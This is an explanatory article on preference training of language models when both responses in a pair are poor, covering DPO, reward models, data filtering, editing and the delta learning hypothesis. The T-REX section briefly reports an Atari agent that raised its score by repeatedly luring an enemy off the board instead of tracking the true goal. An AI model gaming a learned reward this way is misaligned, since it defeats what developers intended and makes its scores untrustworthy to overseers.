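# Learning from preference pairs in which both responses are poor

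## What a preference pair tells a model and what it leaves out

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses, usually after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). The labeller may be a person or another language model. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The label shows only which response is better, not whether either is good. In the usual recipe, both responses are samples from the same imperfect model, so both can be poor.

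Suppose a labeller has to choose between two responses to the prompt "Why does the Earth have seasons?" The first is "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer and farther away in winter." The second is "The Earth moves closer to the Sun in July, so the whole planet has summer at the same time." Both are wrong. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which gives each hemisphere more direct sunlight for half of the year, and the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. The labeller will probably pick the first response, because the second makes the same mistake and adds another, that both hemispheres have summer together.

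A model could learn from that label that the hemispheres have summer at different times, which is true and useful. It could also learn that the distance answer is a good reply to this question, or that short replies are better than long ones. The label fits all three lessons equally well, so which one the model learns depends on the other pairs in the dataset and on the training objective.

### Imitation and reward models

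A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The model being trained is called the policy. With parameters $\theta$, it gives a response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

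Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate a given response by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SFT on the chosen response in the seasons pair makes the distance answer more likely but doesn't train on the July answer, so the model learns the false lesson in full without learning the true one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning several pretrained models on chosen responses did not significantly increase how often the models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They did not find this surprising, since imitation gives the model no information about relative quality.

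A reward model does use the comparison. It is a separate network, $r_\phi(x,y)$ with parameters $\phi$, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To train it on labels, developers need a rule that connects the numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking items from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

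The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: a reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and larger differences approach certainty. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly under $r_\phi$. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.

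The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about labellers, and it can fail. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently given the prompt. They warn that it may not fit when someone edits the rejected response to produce the chosen one, a common way of repairing bad data. When the assumption fails, the reward model still converges, but to the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation of the real preferences.

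### The constant that drops out

Suppose a reward model scores the distance answer 1.2 and the July answer 1.0. The difference is 0.2, which gives a preference probability of $\sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.55. Now suppose both responses in a second pair explain the tilt of the axis correctly, and the slightly clearer one scores 9.2 and the other 9.0. The difference and the preference probability are the same as before. The loss is about 0.60 for each pair, and training pushes the reward model equally hard to widen the gap.

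The same holds for any shift. Add a constant $c(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the reward of every response:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Pairwise labels cannot determine $c(x)$, however many are collected. A reward model trained on them has no natural zero, so a score of 1.2 does not mean "poor" or "good" without a reference point from outside the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on how well it ranks new pairs and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

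Engineers have long known that reward scores have no fixed zero point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, including a fixed offset added to the scores so that answers written by human labellers average 0. Because the whole reward model shares one offset, it does not settle whether a 1.2 on the seasons prompt is better or worse than a 1.2 on a request for a poem. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, scores are comparable only between responses, or features of responses, that are connected by similar training comparisons. In practice one network scores every prompt, so some common level across prompts may emerge through generalisation, but the loss does not enforce it.

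There is a good defence of pairwise training at this point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the missing constant has no effect on the best policy. For a reward function $r$, the policy that best trades reward against distance from the reference model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

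where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies every term by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor and cancels it. The policy has one unit of probability to divide among the responses to a prompt, and for that purpose only relative merit matters.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the rewards of all the responses are right relative to one another, including those of good responses that nobody put in a pair. The seasons pair fixes only the gap between the distance answer and the July answer. A reward function can fit the label perfectly whether it places the correct explanation far above both answers or below both. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about coverage with a theorem that a training step leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if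 that response never appears in the comparisons. The theorem is an idealisation, because a real network shares parameters between responses, so training on one shifts the probabilities of others. Any help that the poor pair gives to the correct explanation has to come through these shared parameters.

What a preference pair leaves out also limits what one can measure. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that the only evaluation grounded in the distribution that generates preference pairs is a form of win rate, which measures how often labellers prefer the policy's responses to a chosen competitor's. A policy that tells people the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer can therefore score very well against a competitor that gives the July answer.

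### What direct preference optimization does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, skips the separate reward model. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is very hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is exactly the kind of constant that Bradley-Terry differences remove. The invisibility of the constant is what makes DPO possible in the first place. The part that remains is the implicit reward,

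$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is positive when the policy makes a response likelier than the reference model does and negative when it makes it less likely. The DPO loss puts implicit rewards where the reward model's scores used to be:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

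The margin is the difference inside the brackets. The loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower the probability of the chosen response as long as it lowers that of the rejected response further. This is called likelihood displacement.

The gradient shows what one pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \; \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

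Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of $y$. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the square bracket pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Whatever the two responses have in common tends to cancel in the bracket, and any opening words they share cancel exactly because the terms for those words are identical. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, study a simplified version of DPO in which each response is a list of features and the pair moves the policy along the difference between the two lists. If a network represented the distance error identically in both answers about the seasons, DPO would leave that error unchanged and act only on the claim about a shared summer. Real networks will not separate the error from the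 claim so cleanly, and the two answers share hardly any opening words.

The factor in front of the bracket, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, is the pair's weight. Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so every response has an implicit reward of 0, whether it is the correct explanation of seasons or the July answer. Every margin is therefore 0, and every pair has the weight $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The seasons pair starts with the same weight as a pair that sets a careful explanation against an insult.

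A pair's weight changes during training. It drops to 0.12 when the policy's margin on the pair reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 when the margin reaches −2. Rafailov and colleagues found this adjustment important because the model could degenerate without it. But the adjustment depends on how far the policy has already moved on the pair, not on the quality gap (the difference in absolute quality between the two responses). *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the equal weighting a defect because some preferences are much stronger than others, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that the ordinary loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

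Two pairs with equal weights can still move the policy by different amounts from the first step, because the length of the bracketed vector depends on the texts and on how the network represents them. These amounts need not reflect how much better the chosen response is.

### A 55 per cent preference and a single label

The Bradley-Terry formula expresses the quality gap as a probability. A reward difference of 0.2 means that labellers prefer the distance answer 55 per cent of the time. Whether the policy receives that information depends on the number of labels.

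Suppose 100 people compare the two seasons answers and 55 prefer the distance answer. If all 100 labels go into training, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.2, where the predicted probability matches the observed share. At the start of training, the 45 contrary labels also cancel most of the push towards the distance answer, leaving a net weight of $0.55 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - 0.45 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.05$ in its favour. A single label for the distance answer gives a weight of 0.5, ten times as much. The loss for that single label keeps shrinking as the margin grows, so the policy keeps widening the margin until training ends or other pairs pull against it.

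Chen and colleagues work out where ideal training would end up if the true share of raters were available. With $\alpha$ as the share who prefer the chosen response, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one of the settings that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the last factor is about 7.4. That is a larger shift than a 55 per cent preference might suggest, but it depends heavily on $\beta$, and at $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 1.2. Because the factor is finite, the reference model can still outweigh it. If the reference model made the July answer ten times as likely as the distance answer, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would still make the July answer about 1.3 times as likely. At $\alpha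 = 1$, the factor is infinite. Chen and colleagues caution against confusing a preference that everyone holds with one that a single rater expressed, but a dataset with one label per pair records both in the same way. When they wrote in 2024, the vast majority of preference datasets had either one rater per pair or only the majority verdict, which is the same for a vote of 55 to 45 as for a vote of 100 to 0.

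Many single labels together can still teach a model how strong a preference is. If a dataset has many pairs like the seasons pair and 45 per cent of their labels go the other way, the opposing updates partly cancel and leave the model with a small margin across the group. This takes a lot of data. Pukdee and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 16 items and a small network. They compared learning from the original scores with learning from scores that kept the same order but spaced the items evenly, which widens the narrowest gaps. The evenly spaced scores gave clearly higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, especially on the pairs with the smallest original gaps, and the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A pair in a real dataset may have few similar pairs, and then there are no contrary labels to offset its single label.

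### Three conditions that often get run together

The seasons pair has low absolute quality, meaning that neither response would score well on a fixed scale, and it has a small quality gap. It has a third problem for a policy that already explains the tilt of the axis, because both responses are worse than what that policy writes. These three conditions can occur separately, as a few variations on the example show.

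| Pair | What the policy usually writes | Both poor on a fixed scale | Small quality gap | Both worse than the policy's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance answer over July answer | The distance answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance answer over July answer | A correct explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance answer over random words | A correct explanation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct but plain explanation over a slightly plainer one | A fuller and clearer explanation | No | Yes | Yes |

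Experiments can also separate the effect of the gap between two responses from the effect of their absolute quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them, and built training pairs from different points in the spread of scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, reached a win rate of 48.18 per cent (corrected for response length) when the chosen response lay two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63 per cent. Every response in that weaker set scored above the model's average, so a small gap can hurt training even when neither response is poor. The later analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, in which pairs with narrow margins are harder to rank correctly, is consistent with this. Absolute quality also has an effect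 of its own, since results improved when Pan and colleagues held the gap constant and raised the quality of the chosen responses.

Whether a pair's responses are worse than the policy's own output depends on the policy as well as the pair. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public preference datasets instead of sampling fresh responses, but responses that were better than one generation of models could write can be worse than what the next generation writes. It also matters which response is worse than the policy's output. Cai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code, always using verified correct programs from GPT-4o as the chosen responses. When they replaced rejected programs from a model of the same size with ones from a one-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent, so using a much weaker model for the rejected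 responses did no harm there. A chosen response worse than what the policy would have written is a harder case, but such pairs may still help, since Cai and colleagues cite work in which pairs from weaker models improved a stronger one.

In a "poor pair", both responses fall below a standard, which may be fixed or may be the policy's current level, and a remedy for one case may not suit the other. Researchers have proposed four main ways to handle such pairs. One is to drop the pair or rewrite its chosen response, so that training does not pull the model towards a poor answer. Another is to train on the pair as it stands, because the difference between two poor responses can show a useful direction for improvement even when neither is worth imitating. A third is to scale the update with the quality gap, so that a narrow preference changes the policy less than a wide one. The last is to add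 an absolute standard to the comparison, so that training makes a response more likely only if it is good, not merely better than the other.

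## The case for dropping or rewriting pairs whose better response is poor

Researchers who would drop or repair poor pairs look first at the chosen response, because training is meant to make it more likely. Pan and colleagues argue that its quality limits what the trained model can reach, and they think it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce a model whose answers are much better than the chosen ones it trained on. On this view, the seasons pair is of almost no use for training a model that should explain the tilt of the Earth's axis, and a developer should delete the pair or repair it by making a correct explanation the chosen response.

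### A good answer that is missing from the data

The coverage theorem mentioned earlier (Theorem 4.1 in Pan and colleagues' paper) is one basis for this view. In symbols, if $y_h$ is a high-reward response that is missing from the comparisons, such as the correct explanation of the seasons, then

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x).$$

The proof assumes that $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ can be adjusted independently for each response. The DPO loss for the seasons pair contains this quantity only for the distance answer and the July answer, so under this assumption training changes only those two values.

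A language model has no such dials, because its responses share parameters. For a small step of size $\alpha$ on one pair, the change in the log-probability of $y_h$ is roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) \approx \alpha\,\beta\,\lambda\; g_h \cdot (g_w - g_l),$$

where $\lambda$ is the pair's weight (½ at the start of training) and $g_h$, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the good, chosen and rejected responses. To this approximation the theorem holds only if the dot product is zero, and there is no reason why it should be. It is positive when the changes that favour the chosen response over the rejected one also favour the good response. For the seasons pair it could have either sign. Moving away from the claim that the whole planet has summer together should help the correct explanation, but moving towards the wording of the distance answer may hurt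 it.

Even if each response had its own independent score, the theorem would not fully hold, because probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose a toy policy with such scores gives the distance answer a probability of 60 per cent, the correct explanation 30 per cent and the July answer 10 per cent. If a training step adds 0.1 to the score of the distance answer and subtracts 0.1 from that of the July answer, the correct explanation falls from 30 to 28.5 per cent. If the July answer had started at 60 per cent and the distance answer at 10, the same step would have raised the correct explanation to 31.5 per cent. So training on a poor pair can lower the probability of the good answer when the chosen mistake is already more probable than the rejected one, and raise it when the rejected mistake is more probable.

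Pan and colleagues' own experiments also rule out a literal reading of the theorem. Training on their weakest set from one dataset doubled the model's score on a benchmark whose questions were not used to build the pairs. The experiments don't rule out the weaker claim that training does not directly make a good response more likely if it is absent from the data, and that any indirect effect may make it less likely. That is a reason to prefer a repaired pair to the original, but it doesn't show that the original does harm.

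### When DPO turns into imitation

Theorem 4.5 concerns a setup in which the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model. The model being trained writes the rejected responses, and keeps writing new ones as it changes. For small $\beta$, Pan and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{fix}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

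where $\pi_{\text{fix}}$ is the distribution of the chosen responses. The first term is the SFT loss on those responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The rejected responses nearly vanish for a simple reason. When $\beta$ is small, every pair's weight stays close to ½, so the rejected side contributes about half the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples. That average is exactly zero:

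$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

When training pushes down each response in proportion to how often the policy generates it, the pushes cancel out. Only the pull towards the chosen responses and the penalty remain.

If the fixed source supplies a poor chosen response, such as the distance answer, DPO in this setup teaches the model to imitate it, much as SFT would. The effect can be worse for a policy that already explains the tilt, because the setup automatically labels the policy's correct explanation as rejected.

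Pan and colleagues checked the theorem by comparing this form of DPO with further SFT on the same high-quality chosen responses. The two gave similar results on two datasets. The largest difference was on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a language model judges a model's answers against those of a fixed reference model. DPO scored 37.6 per cent there and SFT 35.8 when the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. (These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's liking for long answers, as are all the AlpacaEval figures below.)

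A similar arrangement failed badly in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of what makes a preference dataset work. The chosen responses were high-scoring ones from other models, and the rejected responses were low-scoring ones from the model being trained. The model averaged 15.88 on three benchmarks, against 29.39 when both the chosen and the rejected responses could come from either source. On two benchmarks it ended close to where it had started, and on the third it fell from 24.3 to 19.3. Because the rejected responses were a fixed, low-scoring selection, the average that vanishes in Theorem 4.5 may not have vanished here. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial features that showed which model had written each response. A developer who replaces every poor chosen response with one from a stronger model could run into the same problem.

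### Improving one side at a time

Pan and colleagues also tested directly whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They collected five responses for each prompt and had a reward model rank them from best to worst. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 on pairs of these responses. In one set of runs they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one, and in another they always used the best as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. Before this training the model scored 12.7.

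| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen response varies, rejected is always the worst | Rejected response varies, chosen is always the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved the score by only 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the corresponding ranges were 5.7 and 1.7 points. The middle column mixes two changes, because a better chosen response also widens the gap between it and the worst response. However, better chosen responses still helped when Pan and colleagues held the gap constant.

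These results support replacing poor chosen responses much more than deleting pairs. Even the low-over-worst pairs raised the model's score from 12.7 to 25.8, so a developer with nothing better would have been wrong to discard them. (Low here means fourth of the five responses, which need not be bad on a fixed scale.) The results with Open Assistant 2 were less encouraging. Low-over-worst pairs raised the AlpacaEval score only to 15.2 and lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5. Best-over-worst pairs lowered the IFEval score only to 72.3.

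Mixing in the model's own samples as rejected responses did not make up for poor chosen ones. With 10 per cent of such data, the AlpacaEval score rose by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good and by 1.9 when they were poor.

In a study by He and colleagues, a language model with 70 billion parameters scored every response on an absolute scale from 0 to 9 instead of ranking them. The researchers sorted pairs into three bands by the score of the chosen response: 8 or more, exactly 7, and 6 or less. They gave each band a similar spread of quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses, then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues used, with 30,000 pairs per run. Models trained on the high band scored 9.35 points higher on average across the benchmarks than models trained on the low band, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user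 questions. The researchers argue that two competent but distinguishable responses give a clear signal, whereas training on low-scoring pairs risks amplifying the noise in poor responses.

The 9.35-point difference is between a dataset made entirely of good pairs and one made entirely of poor pairs, a choice few developers face. He and colleagues also built up a recipe one step at a time, and preferring high scores raised the average from 42.60 to 43.96. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what a quality filter adds to a reasonable dataset. Even so, they kept the number of pairs at 14,000 throughout, so the result assumes that a developer can replace the removed pairs with good ones. The bands may also have contained different prompts, a problem Pan and colleagues avoided by using the same prompts in every run.

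### Setting a minimum standard

A quality floor keeps a pair only if the chosen response meets a fixed standard. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used one in training a model that answers questions about images. For each prompt, strong models wrote a checklist and marked some criteria as essential. The model being trained then produced 32 responses, and an LLM judge gave each response no, half or full credit on every criterion.

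A chosen response needed full marks on every essential criterion, except that it could get a half mark on one. A rejected response had to fail an essential criterion outright or get half marks on two. Yu and colleagues also required a minimum difference in total score, and they discarded any prompt for which no pair qualified. A checklist for the seasons question would surely make the tilt of the axis essential, so the distance answer could be used only as a rejected response.

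With all these rules in place, the trained model averaged 61.01 on an in-house benchmark, compared with 58.36 without the essential-criteria rules for the chosen and rejected responses. The floor on the chosen response accounts for some of that difference, but Yu and colleagues removed both rules together, so its share is unknown. The method also takes a lot of computation. The judge marks every response three times to reduce noise, which comes to 96 passes per prompt on top of writing the checklist, and the discarded prompts contribute nothing to training.

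Whether filtering helps can depend on the standard used to judge responses. On three public tests of visual question answering, Yu and colleagues compared their checklists with a cruder filter based on outcomes, such as whether the final answer is correct. The outcome filter lowered the model's average from 81.14 to 75.82, while the checklists raised it to 82.69. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so a chosen response can pass an outcome test and still be poor.

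### Editing the response

Editing keeps the prompt and improves the chosen response. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta let annotators pick the better of two responses and then improve it by hand or by giving the model feedback, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one at the top. An annotator with the seasons pair could have added the tilt of the axis, and training would then have directly favored the correct explanation, which the original pair did not do. Every edited pair takes skilled human time, and Meta did not publish a comparison that isolates the gain from editing. Editing also makes the two responses dependent on each other, which Pukdee and colleagues warned can break the Bradley-Terry assumption.

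Automatic editing costs less, but Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) found little benefit from it in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They tried Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises a response and then rewrites it. On five of six measures, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the edited responses did worse than one trained on the originals, though mostly by small amounts.

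Finding a better chosen response elsewhere has also given disappointing results on hard prompts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tried picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five, and then taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change improved results on AlpacaEval 2, which counts against the idea that the quality of the chosen response limits how much the policy can improve. However, the second attempt seems to have paired another model's chosen responses with the policy's own rejected ones, a setup similar to the one that failed for He and colleagues.

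### Rewriting the prompt

Sometimes every response is poor because the prompt is vague or leaves out something the model needs. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts, sampling up to 16 responses to each and scoring them with a reward model. With 16 samples, the best response averaged 0.150 for clear, complete prompts and 0.128 for weak ones, while the worst averaged 0.092 and 0.063. More sampling did not close the gap, which suggests that weak prompts limit how good the chosen response can be.

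They rewrite the prompt and sample again. The model being trained writes two responses. If the lower-scoring one falls below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and then revises it. The model answers the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to three times. Training on the resulting pairs raised AlpacaEval scores from 11.90 to 18.78 for the Llama 3 model and from 12.95 to 14.60 for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

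The method adds two GPT-4o calls per sample, at a cost of about $0.0026. It also changes the meaning of some prompts. Human reviewers found that 88.4 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept the core task.

The gain also depends heavily on the reward model. The jump from 11.90 to 18.78 came when one reward model both picked the prompts to rewrite and labelled the pairs. When a different reward model did the labelling, the Llama model's score rose only from 11.71 to 13.86. In a further test with yet another reward model, it rose from 16.56 to 17.20. Lee and colleagues also tried rewriting during online training, where the model repeatedly generates new pairs and learns from them. After three rounds, the improvement on the same measure was 0.3 to 0.7 points. Rewriting seems to help, but the rise to 18.78 is the largest of these gains.

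### Whether filtering removes the hardest prompts

The main objection to filtering by response quality is that it could remove the prompts a model has the most to learn from, because models write their worst responses to the hardest prompts.

Filters of this kind seem to remove hard prompts. Xiao and colleagues measured the difficulty of each UltraFeedback prompt by the average reward of ten sampled responses. When they sorted a sample of prompts into four levels this way, the levels matched GPT-4o's difficulty ratings in more than 85 per cent of cases. A minimum score for the chosen response depends on the best sample instead of the average, so it would keep a hard prompt that happened to get one good response, but it would presumably remove most hard prompts.

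However, when Xiao and colleagues dropped the hardest quarter of the prompts, the AlpacaEval scores of two small models rose slightly, even though the models had less training data. Training on only the easiest 30 per cent also improved results, both on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, where losing difficult prompts might be expected to lower scores. Training on the hardest quarter alone still helped, raising one model's score from 18.10 to 24.23, but training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.53.

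The advantage of easier prompts almost disappeared for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 34.31 on hard prompts and 34.76 on easier ones. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models can use hard prompts. This is only one comparison, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024. But if the pattern holds, today's far stronger models would gain little from dropping the prompts that those models found hard.

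Other results on filtering are mixed. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that removing difficult examples improved DPO for four models on two datasets. It defines difficult examples as those with high validation loss, which depends on the responses as well as the prompt. The benefit was larger on the dataset known to contain wrong labels, so some of the difficult pairs may have been mislabelled. But Lee and colleagues found that filtering the original data by reward lowered their Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 11.90 to 9.00. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, also describes the gains from earlier filters as not robust enough.

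Part of the disagreement may come from treating hard prompts and bad prompts alike. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of several preference datasets, rates more than three quarters of UltraFeedback's prompts as good or excellent. It rates a noticeable share of the prompts in HelpSteer, another public dataset, as average or worse, and many of those lack context or a clear purpose. Rewriting such a prompt could fix it, and deleting it would lose little. A prompt such as "Why does the Earth have seasons?" is already clear, so when both responses to it are poor, the fix is to replace the chosen response.

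## The case for training on the difference between two poor responses

Replacing a poor chosen response works only if someone can supply a better one. For a problem that no person or model can yet solve, every available response may be poor, and a developer who drops poor pairs would then have nothing to train on. Some researchers would train on these pairs anyway, arguing that a model can learn from the difference between a bad response and a worse one until it produces better responses than either.

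A model that already explains the tilt of the Earth's axis would gain nothing from copying either answer in the seasons pair. But learning to prefer the distance answer to the July answer might improve its explanations by making them more careful about the two hemispheres.

### Learning from ranked bad play

Researchers tried this idea in games and robotics before they tried it on language models. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from demonstrations of a task. They usually look for a reward that makes the demonstrations close to the best possible behaviour, so an agent that learns from a bad player also plays badly. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead ranked the demonstrations from worst to best and looked for a reward that explained the ranking.

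Their method, T-REX, gives each state $s$ of a game a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$ and adds up the rewards over a stretch of play $\tau$. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that stretch $\tau_j$ ranks above stretch $\tau_i$:

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r_\theta(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r_\theta(s)\Big).$$

Suppose the better demonstrations get further through a level. A reward that rises with progress fits the ranking, and it may keep rising past the furthest point any demonstration reached. An agent that learns to maximise this reward will then try to go further than the demonstrations did.

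T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. An agent that imitated the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still performed well with up to about 15 per cent of the pairwise rankings wrong.

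T-REX scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert it scored about 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, but Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward did not track the true score well beyond the demonstrations. The agent had found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board. A large gain over the demonstrations therefore does not prove that the agent learned the intended behavior from the ranking.

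Unlike DPO, T-REX also trains an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames, during which the agent tries moves that no demonstration contained and gets a score for each. DPO on a fixed set of pairs never scores a new response, so any improvement beyond the pairs has to come through shared parameters.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave the idea its name and tested it on language models. The "delta" is the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on whatever measure the developer wants to improve. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

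1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it harms the model or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond $\mu(x,y_w)$.

"Poor" here means poor relative to the policy, not on a fixed scale. The hypothesis claims only that some pairs of poor responses help training, so one successful dataset would confirm it even if others failed. It would be more useful for a developer to know how common such pairs are and how much they help.

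In a first test, Geng and colleagues removed from the UltraFeedback dataset every response written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They then trained that model and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the larger model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The smaller model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

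A second test controlled the quality of the chosen responses more tightly. The chosen responses were the eight-billion-parameter model's own answers to 50,000 prompts, and the rejected ones came from the three-billion-parameter model. No chosen response could therefore be better than what the larger model already wrote. DPO raised that model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 62.7. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, the average fell to 63.2. This makes it less likely that DPO on these texts would have produced the gain regardless of which responses were preferred. But the 0.4-point gain is small, and differences of this size could partly be noise.

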